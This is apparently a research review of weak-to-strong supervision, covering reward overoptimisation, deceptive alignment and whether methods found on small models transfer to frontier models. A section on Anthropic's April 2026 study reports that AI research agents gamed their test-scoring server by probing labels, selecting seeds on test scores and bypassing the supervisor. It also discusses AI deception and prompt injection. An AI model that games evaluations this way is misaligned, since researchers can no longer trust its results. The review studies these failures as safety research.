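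| Some questions have no factual answer | The dataset mixes maths solutions with political value judgements | Be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics |

No method did reliably well on any of these. Another test used public statements that varied in both truth and political leaning (left or right). Most methods picked up the political difference, even when the prompt was about truth. Combining several predictors, or adding correct labels from the easy task, helped only partly.

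A person supervising a superhuman model would probably face all these difficulties, and might not know which feature was most salient to the model. Canavan and colleagues used fairly small models that had to answer without written reasoning, so more capable models may do better. But the evidence so far suggests that the knowledge test students bring with them makes the results of weak supervision look too good. The DINO and blog experiments show that students can use knowledge nobody taught them directly, but both involved a simple concept that people already had a word for.

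### From choosing answers to carrying out tasks

Most test students choose between two answers. Frontier models write programs, search for information and take many steps towards a goal, and an early mistake can ruin the later steps. Weak supervision may work on quiz questions but not on these longer tasks.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a weak model's successes and failures to train a stronger one on tasks in three simulated environments: an online shop, a set of science experiments and a household. The weak model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, attempted each task several times. The researchers merged its attempts into a tree that shows where successful and failed attempts diverged. They then searched the tree to assemble the best sequence of steps, and trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on these sequences.

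| Average reward (out of 100) | Shop | Science | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Strong model trained on expert examples | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Strong model trained on the weak model's attempts | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Ceiling | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

These figures imply PGRs of 88%, 108% and 89%, far better than OpenAI's results for reward modelling. But the environment, rather than the weak model, judged whether each of the weak model's attempts had achieved the goal, so the strong model learned from correct feedback on poor attempts. A person supervising a superhuman system might have neither the time nor the knowledge to give such feedback. Ye and colleagues also argue that when the weak model's attempts are uninformative, their student falls back to the level of the model trained on expert examples, which suggests that the student had also learned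 from such examples.

The results do show that a strong model can learn from a weak one's failures, and a better weak model was more useful. In the shop, a Llama 3 student's score rose from 60.8 to 63.7 with attempts from the 7-billion-parameter weak model, and to 65.3 with attempts from the 13-billion-parameter one. To test weak supervision properly, researchers could repeat the experiment with the weak model judging which attempts succeeded, and use the environment's scores only for the final test.

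A student's earlier training also affects what it can learn from poor feedback. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on reasoning problems under three forms of weak supervision. Some models' training reward soon stopped rising, and these models did not generalise. They gave correct answers after reasoning that didn't justify them, which suggests memorisation. Models that generalised improved more slowly and for longer. Finetuning a model on written-out reasoning before reinforcement learning made generalisation possible in all three settings, while finetuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not.

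Experiments with base models may sometimes underestimate how well weak feedback works, because frontier models have already had extensive training in reasoning and might learn more from the same feedback than an unprepared student. But the added training could just as well make a model better at working out what its supervisor wants to hear. It is therefore unclear whether moving from short answers to long tasks makes weak supervision work better or worse overall, and only experiments on long tasks with weak judges can settle the question.

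### Does a weakly supervised reward model survive optimisation?

In their reward modelling experiments, Burns and colleagues measured only how often the student predicted people's preferences correctly. They left using the student as a reward model to train another model for future work. Accuracy on ordinary responses is not enough to show that this would work, because training would push the other model towards whatever responses score highest, including unusual ones that the reward model gets wrong.

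Suppose there are 1,000 possible responses to a request. The reward model ranks 990 of them perfectly but gives its highest scores to the other 10, which are all bad. If a researcher tests it on random pairs, only about 2% of the pairs include one of the bad responses, so its accuracy is at least 98%. But a model that picks the highest-scoring response will always pick a bad one.

Researchers call this problem overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes an experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, then trained a language model to score highly on a proxy. The proxy's score nearly always kept rising. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the gold model's score can eventually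 fall as optimisation continues. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

This experiment is almost the reverse of a weak-to-strong one, in which a large reward model learns from a small model's labels. Here, a small reward model learned from the labels of a larger "gold" model. A large reward model might be harder to exploit, but in a weak-to-strong experiment it learns from labels containing mistakes that the gold model's labels did not, and another model can exploit any mistake it has learned.

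Two later experiments included the reinforcement learning stage. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, the reward model trained on easier maths problems guided training on harder ones. The resulting models did better than models given problems and answers from all five difficulty levels, whether those models were finetuned or trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The labels for the easy problems were good, so the result doesn't show what happens when the supervisor makes mistakes.

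In the more realistic test, Wen and colleagues used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses and trained a reward model on the labels. They then used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet over 250,000 attempts at maths, coding and instruction-following tasks. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on Anthropic's human labels. The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were particularly good.

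This is encouraging, because so much training gave the assistant plenty of opportunity to exploit a bad reward model. But the final scores came from another reward model, the one Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, and not from people. If both reward models overrated the same kinds of response, the scores would not have revealed it. The experiment also had no weak supervisor, so it can't show whether a weak supervisor's mistakes would survive in the reward model and do damage later.

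PGR measured without a reinforcement learning stage is therefore probably too optimistic a guide to training an assistant. Burns and colleagues partly address this by assuming, in their alignment plan, that either researchers can make the reward model robust or a small amount of optimisation will be enough. People could instead ask the student questions directly, such as whether a piece of code is safe, without training anything against its answers. This would avoid overoptimisation, but they would still have to decide how far to trust the answers.

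### Students with aims of their own

Burns and colleagues also assume that base models will not be deceptive, however capable they become, because they expect these models to have no long-term goals and so no reason to mislead anyone. Alignment researchers call a model deceptively aligned if it behaves as its developers want during training because doing so serves some other goal. If base models don't do this, developers can elicit their knowledge first and then use it to build a safe assistant.

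The three-run experiment cannot test this assumption because its student answers separate questions and has nothing to gain from a wrong answer. A high PGR shows that weak labels can bring out the abilities of a passive student like this one, but it doesn't show whether they can do the same for a model with a reason to hide its abilities. If such a model also held back in the ceiling run, its ceiling would fall along with its score as a student, and PGR could remain high despite the problem.

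*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) deliberately gives the student conflicting goals. A model that has to be both helpful and harmless, for example, may become less harmless as it becomes more helpful. The paper calls this loss the "conflict tax". To find where it occurs, the paper compares the student with a reference student trained for only one of the goals, and sorts the test cases by whether the weak and strong models each know the answer. A loss on cases that the strong model knows and the weak one doesn't counts as "weak-to-strong deception", because the weak supervisor could not notice it. The paper cautiously concludes in its subtitle that strong models may deceive weak ones.

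"Deception" is a strong word for this. The researchers supplied the second goal, and the student may have done worse on unfamiliar cases because the weak labels gave it the least guidance there. The same doubt applies to the "blind-spot deception" that Osooli and colleagues measured. The practical concern remains even if no model intended to deceive, since a good average score can hide failures on the cases that people cannot check.

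Experiments with passive students give overly optimistic results if superhuman systems have conflicting aims, but this difference does no harm otherwise. OpenAI replies that people can start from a base model without long-term goals, which is reasonable for the models in its experiments. This reply is less reassuring for a system whose abilities come largely from reinforcement learning on long tasks, because such training rewards the persistent pursuit of a goal. There may then be no version of the system with the superhuman knowledge but without the goals.

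### Telling the student how good its feedback is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of reducing the damage from bad feedback. Each training example includes a description of the answer's judge, such as "strongly conservative" or "easily swayed". When the model is in use, the prompt describes an ideal judge instead. The hope is that the model learns how its answers should depend on the judge and applies this to a better judge than any described in training.

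In the first experiment, researchers trained three versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on politically slanted articles. The articles came with correct descriptions of their slant for one version, shuffled descriptions for another, and no descriptions for the third. The researchers then asked all three for unbiased answers to 1,350 new pairs of political questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers as even-handed 64.8% of the time for the version trained with correct descriptions, compared with 49.4% and 49.8% for the other two. But the Llama model scored 82.0% before this training, so the correct descriptions prevented only part of the decline. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also closely related to the model that wrote the training articles, which may have influenced its ratings.

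In the second experiment, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit sum, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to say whether it was right. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how easily swayed the judge was. The researchers then told the model that the judge could not be swayed at all.

| Training | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Accuracy (%) |
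|---|---|---|
| No description of the judge | 47.9 | 51.5 |
| Descriptions in random order | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6 | 73.8 |

Training runs differed greatly, which the averages don't show. In six of the nine runs with correct descriptions, the model learned to respond strongly to them, while in the other three it kept the original model's habit of agreeing with the user.

These experiments are more about imitation than hidden aims, since neither student had a goal that conflicted with the researchers'. They suggest that a student that knows what its feedback rewards can sometimes be steered away from copying the feedback's faults. Harris and colleagues present them as small demonstrations, and both involve single answers instead of long tasks. The method depends on an accurate description of the feedback's faults. The researchers could provide one because they had introduced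 the faults themselves, but people supervising a superhuman model would often not know which of their judgements were mistaken.

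## Do methods found on small models work on frontier models?

Anthropic's April 2026 project provides the most direct published test of whether weak-to-strong training methods developed on small models also improve much larger ones. In the project, AI agents invented and tested the methods, and almost closed the performance gap between two small models. When the researchers applied one of the agents' better methods to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic production model, they found no clear improvement.

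### From 0.23 to 0.97

The technical account by Wen and colleagues describes three tasks, each with two possible answers. The supervisor was always Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Task | What the model decides | Training data and familiar test | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Which of two responses is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
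| Maths | Whether a solution is correct | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the AIME competition, 2024 and 2025 |
| Coding | Whether a program is correct | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task. They trained the student on all the weak labels, on only the most confident ones, or on labels obtained without a supervisor. In the fourth method, they used reinforcement learning to teach the student to write critiques that would help the supervisor judge. The best of the four had a PGR of 0.23.

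Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days. Each had a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. In a comparison run without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under 0.7.

The comparison with the two researchers was uneven because they were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more combined working time. The agents could also have their work scored as often as they liked, which makes the 0.97 result hard to interpret.

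### How the test set became a tuning set

Researchers normally choose between versions of a method on one set of examples, the validation set, and keep a separate test set for a final check. The agents did not have the correct labels, but they could send predictions for the test questions to a server and receive the PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that letting the agents do this without limit turned the test set into a validation set.

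This inflates the best score even if nobody cheats. Suppose an agent tries 100 equally good versions of a method, and each measured PGR has random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 100 scores will typically be about 0.125 too high.

Some agents exploited the server more deliberately. One trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training), kept the copy with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out the correct labels for the five test examples they were least sure about, by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose.

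Agents also found other ways to bypass the supervisor. On maths, an agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by the model that had written them and found which groups had more errors. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

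The researchers had developed methods only on the chat task, which was the hardest to cheat on, so they could use maths and coding as a fresh check. They applied two of the agents' methods to these tasks, adjusting numerical settings but not adding or removing components. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, where the best human-tuned result was about half as high. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on coding. It relied heavily on judgements the student made before training, which were much worse for programs than for maths.

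These results are better evidence than the 0.97, and they suggest that the best method's success wasn't due only to the quirks of one test set. But every test used the same two Qwen models, so the method could still depend on something particular to that pair.

### The method that went to Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic's summary describes the method tried on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* (2026) calls it the winning method. But according to the technical account, the method tried on Sonnet 4 was a different one, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The method with a PGR of 0.97 may never have been tried on a production model.

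The transferred method treats each weak label as evidence about the right answer instead of as the answer itself. It combines this evidence with the strong model's own opinion:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which of two responses is better. Repeat the question with, say, three wordings and both orders of the responses, and record each time how strongly the model leans towards one of them. This lean is called the margin.
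2. For each example, note how confident the supervisor is, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether they point the same way as the weak label.
3. Use these features to estimate how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example. This step needs no correct labels, because it looks for the error rates that best explain the weak labels.
4. Combine the weak label with the strong model's opinion by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The result is the posterior label.
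5. Train the student on the posterior labels.
6. Replace the untrained model's opinions with the trained student's, estimate the supervisor's reliability again, and recalculate the labels. Do this twice.

For example, suppose the supervisor says that response B is better. On examples like this, it chooses B 70% of the time when B really is better and 30% of the time when A is. If the strong model initially gives A an 80% chance of being better, Bayes' rule gives:

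Chance that A is better = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The posterior label now favours A, reversing the supervisor's label. If the strong model had given A only a 52% chance, the same calculation would give 0.32, and at 50%, where the model favours neither answer, it would give 0.30. When the strong model's margins are small, the method can therefore barely correct the weak labels, and using it is much like plain training on them.

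For Sonnet 4, the researchers used a dataset of helpfulness preferences and Anthropic's production training system. Their best configuration raised the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The base model's margins on the production data were too small to correct many labels.

Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit Sonnet 4's judgment properly. They had asked it for a single letter, A or B, without letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigned to longer continuations. This explanation is plausible, since Sonnet 4 is far more capable than the 4-billion-parameter student that gave a usable signal, but they did not test it. The production data may instead have contained more pairs of responses that were almost equally good, in which case a better way of asking might not have helped much.

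A researcher can easily spot small margins without correct labels, and so could check for this problem before training. Large margins would be harder to interpret, because a model can be confidently wrong.

### What one failed transfer can show

The result shows that a high PGR on one small pair does not guarantee a measurable gain on a production model. It can't show that the size of the model was the reason, because the researchers changed the model, the data and the training system together:

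| | Public chat data | Production data |
|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen models | PGR of 0.78 | No result reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No result reported | 0.5 points better, within noise |

The two missing experiments would help separate the causes. If the method also failed when the small models trained on the production data, the data would be the likely problem. If it worked in that test but failed with Sonnet 4 on the public data, the likely problem would be the model or its training system.

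The published gain is also a change in score rather than a PGR, so it doesn't show how much of the possible improvement was achieved. A gain of 0.5 points would be half of the possible improvement if correct labels would have raised the score by one point, but only a twentieth if they would have raised it by ten. A gain within the noise could as easily be a small real improvement as no improvement.

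We also can't tell from one failure how often such methods fail. Even if 70% of the agents' methods worked on production models, a method picked at random would still fail 30% of the time. Wen and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt, which is that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's 2023 experiments included a more successful test of transfer. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods only on smaller models and 8 of the 22 language datasets. They checked results against the correct labels many times during development, so they could easily have accidentally fitted a method to those models and datasets. They didn't use GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, for tuning, so its results are a fair test of whether the methods transfer.

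The confidence loss passed this test, producing a large improvement when the gap between supervisor and student was widest and GPT-4 was the student. But the researchers gave the student's own predictions more weight for the largest students, so the method was not quite the same at every size. Anyone applying it to a still larger model would have to decide whether to raise the weight again.

The test was also easier than Anthropic's. GPT-4 came from the same family as the smaller models, and the group used the same kind of yes-or-no questions throughout. Anthropic went from Qwen models to a Claude model and from public to production data. The OpenAI result shows that a weak-to-strong method can carry over to a frontier model of its time within one family, but it gives much less evidence about whether a method can carry over between families.

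As a second shortcut, Burns and colleagues often tested an idea first by training only a linear classifier on a frozen model's activations, which is faster than finetuning the whole model. These quick trials were useful for finding promising methods but less reliable for choosing between them. The confidence loss and bootstrapping both showed promise in the trials and later worked in full finetuning. Two simpler losses that rewarded confident answers also looked helpful in the trials, but they generally did less well than the confidence loss in full finetuning.

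### Ten fixes on larger models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), Anthropic's second study of the year, tested transfer for a different kind of method. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each of ten problems for up to 48 hours, and each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

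The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, averaged over several public benchmarks. A method failed if it clearly reduced the model's general abilities. The researchers then repeated a leading method for each problem on a larger model.

| Problem | Gap closed on the small model (%) | Small model → larger model | Size ratio |
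|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96 | Qwen 2B → Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Deception | 82 | Gemma 2B → Gemma 9B | 4.5 |
| Prompt injection | 79 | Qwen 2B → Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | 67 | Phi 3.8B → Olmo 7B | 1.8 |
| Social bias | 60 | Olmo 7B → Phi 14B | 2 |
| Privacy violation | 57 | Phi 3.8B → Phi 14B | 3.7 |
| Power seeking | 41 | Llama 3B → Phi 14B | 4.7 |
| Hallucination | 40 | Llama 3B → Llama 8B | 2.7 |
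| Concealing uncertainty | 39 | Olmo 7B → Phi 14B | 2 |
| Sycophancy | 26 | Qwen 2B → Qwen 4B | 2 |

All ten methods also improved the larger model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In four cases the larger model came from a different family, so these methods did not depend entirely on one developer's models.

The researchers had already used the small models' scores on this benchmark to choose which leading method to try on the larger models, so it was not a completely fresh test. Petri provided a cleaner check. In this tool, one AI model invents difficult conversations to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the responses. The larger models did at least as well with the agents' methods as without them in conversations of one, three and five turns.

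This is a better record than the one attempt with Sonnet 4, but a 14-billion-parameter model is much smaller than a frontier model, and the largest increase in model size was less than a factor of five. According to Anthropic's short account, the researchers also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a production model would normally go through.

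The August study also differs from weak-to-strong training because it had no weak supervisor whose mistakes the model might copy. The agents received scores from benchmarks with fixed rules or from capable AI judges. In Petri, the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model than those it rated. In 74% of the methods, the model generated some of its own training examples, so a larger model could supply better ones. A weak-to-strong method has to work with labels from a supervisor that does not improve when the student gets larger.

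Chen and colleagues also tried a search that didn't depend on transfer from a smaller model. Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data that would improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and tested each attempt on that model. After more than 50 attempts in about 60 hours, the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same audit to pick the best attempt and to score it. Searching on the large model avoids the risk that a method won't transfer, but each attempt takes more computing power. In similar week-long runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, each agent had eight graphics processors to itself.

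### How well do small runs predict large ones?

Neither Anthropic study measured whether the ranking of methods stays the same as models grow. Researchers have studied this more systematically for pretraining data, because developers can't afford to train a large model on every candidate dataset. Instead, they train a small model on each one and hope the best dataset for small models is also best for large ones.

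A common measure is decision accuracy, which *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) defines as follows:

Decision accuracy = pairs of datasets that small and large models rank the same way / all pairs

*DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 datasets two at a time. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which dataset was better for models with 1 billion parameters in about 80% of pairs, while guessing would give 50%. Eight methods of extrapolating from several small sizes did no better for the same amount of compute.

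How well small training runs predict results on large models depends partly on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Across more than 20,000 training runs, *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found a rank correlation below 0.75 between small and large models when the small ones used standard learning rates. With much lower rates, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model tested. Using the same settings at both sizes therefore doesn't necessarily give the best predictions.

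Small models can also be too small to predict how larger ones behave. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data had very similar effects on the largest model and on models up to 175 times smaller, but models 370 times smaller predicted the largest model's behaviour poorly. One reason for such failures is that very small models score at or near chance on many benchmarks, so differences between their scores are mostly noise.

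All of these studies compare datasets, but weak-to-strong researchers have to compare training methods, for which the evidence is thinner and less encouraging. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared ways of training models after pretraining under identical conditions and found that their ranking can reverse with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, a reinforcement learning method called SGRPO beat direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, by 8.9 percentage points. None of 20 published variants of DPO outperformed the original. If the true differences between methods are small, their ranking depends partly on chance variation between training runs and would be unstable even if model size had no effect.

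None of these figures applies directly to weak-to-strong training, which involves two models. How well a method works may depend on the size of the student, the size of the supervisor or the gap between them. The 80% figure from *DataDecide* is for a less than sevenfold increase in model size, and its "large" models were smaller than the student in Anthropic's April study.

### Why transfer can fail in both directions

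A method that works on small models can fail on large ones because it depends on a feature of the original data or models. The August study shows how easily this happens when researchers use too few tests. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing, and saw its scores on only one benchmark. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on one the agents had not seen, but on two others it widened the gap by 12% and closed 2% of it. Three more teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark. Each team's winning method improved the score on its own benchmark but changed the average score on three others by at most 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale.

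An unfamiliar test set doesn't always reveal that a method depends on patterns in its development data. In the April study, methods that exploited such patterns in the maths and coding data also worked on the harder test problems, which evidently shared them. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend developing methods on several kinds of task and using an entirely new dataset for the final test.

The opposite error is to discard a method because small models can't use it. The agents' ideas that involved reinforcement learning, or learning from examples in the prompt, mostly failed on the 4-billion-parameter student, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable models. Researchers could also have rejected the confidence loss if they had tested it only on small students, because it made those students slightly worse. This error is harder to discover because researchers don't normally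 test rejected methods on large models. The Sonnet 4 experiment could reveal that small-model results had overstated a method's benefit, but it couldn't identify methods that had been wrongly rejected.

Methods can also fail to transfer from large models to small ones. A method that relies on a model's ability to judge an answer without any training may work on a frontier model and be useless on a small one. This matters for researchers who try to reproduce a company's results on the open models they can afford.

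The agents' methods relied on different features of the strong model, so they probably would not all fail under the same conditions. The table lists five methods from the April study and their PGR on the chat task.

| Method | PGR | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Search guided by internal signals | 0.93 | Activations that separate better from worse responses, and answers that stay the same when the two responses change places |
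| Posterior labels | 0.78 | Clear preferences before training |
| Selecting examples by similarity | 0.75 | Activations that place examples with the same weak label close together |
| Confident labels first, then all labels | 0.68 | A supervisor whose confidence indicates which labels are right |
| Softening labels that are hard to learn | 0.62 | Training errors that shrink faster on informative examples than on noise |

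The fourth method does not use the strong model's initial preferences, so the small margins that made the posterior labels fail would not affect it directly. It could have done better on Sonnet 4 despite its lower PGR on the small models. Researchers could make predictions like this before an expensive run, and they would learn more from testing them than from just trying the method with the highest score.

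### A test that would measure transfer

To find out how well small models predict the results of weak-to-strong methods on large ones, researchers would have to carry several methods through several sizes. A workable version could look like this:

1. Choose about eight methods before training any large model. Include plain training on weak labels, training on the student's own labels, and some methods that did poorly on small models.
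2. Use at least two model families and four sizes of student. In one series, keep the same supervisor throughout. In another, let the supervisor grow with the student, so that the effect of size can be separated from the effect of the gap.
3. Use three or more datasets, including the one intended for the largest model, and run every method on all of them with the small models too.
4. Give each method the same tuning budget at every size. Choose settings without looking at the test set, and score each finished student on it once.
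5. Write down the ranking that the small models predict, then train the largest students.
6. Report the scores of the supervisor, student and ceiling along with PGR, and repeat each run with several random seeds.

The second step is necessary because using a larger student with the same supervisor also widens the gap between them. In OpenAI's chess experiments, PGR fell as this gap widened, so a method could appear to fail because of the student's size when the gap was the actual cause.

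Methods that did poorly on small models are included in case only large models can use them. Testing more than the winners also helps because a ranking may not identify the best method. Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits on methods from different positions in their rankings for two of the ten problems. For deception, the harm score was 8.1 for one of the worst methods, 5.4 for a middling one and 5.7 for the winner. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. The rankings were useful for avoiding bad methods but hardly distinguished the good from the best. If transfer between model sizes works the same way, researchers should take several good methods to the large model.

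Decision accuracy would be a suitable main result. With eight methods, it is the share of the 28 pairs that come out in the same order on the small and large students. Swapping two nearly equal methods lowers this share but does little harm, so researchers should also report the regret, which is the difference in score on the large model between its best method and the method that did best on the small models. If those methods score 81% and 80%, the regret is one point, even if the rest of the ranking has changed.

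The test sets would have to be large. At about 70% accuracy and with 5,000 independent questions, the difference between two students' scores has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a gain of 0.5 points would be too small to detect. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 points would take about 67,000 questions. Comparing the students' answers question by question would require fewer questions but would not remove the variation between training runs.

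With three datasets and three random seeds, testing eight methods takes 72 student runs for each model size and family. That is practical for models with a few billion parameters, but not for a frontier model. Researchers could run the full set on the smaller sizes and test only three methods on the frontier model: the predicted best, a middling one, and one that failed on the small models but seemed to need abilities they lack. If the third method did best, choosing methods on small models would discard useful ideas. If all three did about equally well, the small models' ranking would be of little use, even if every method beat plain training.
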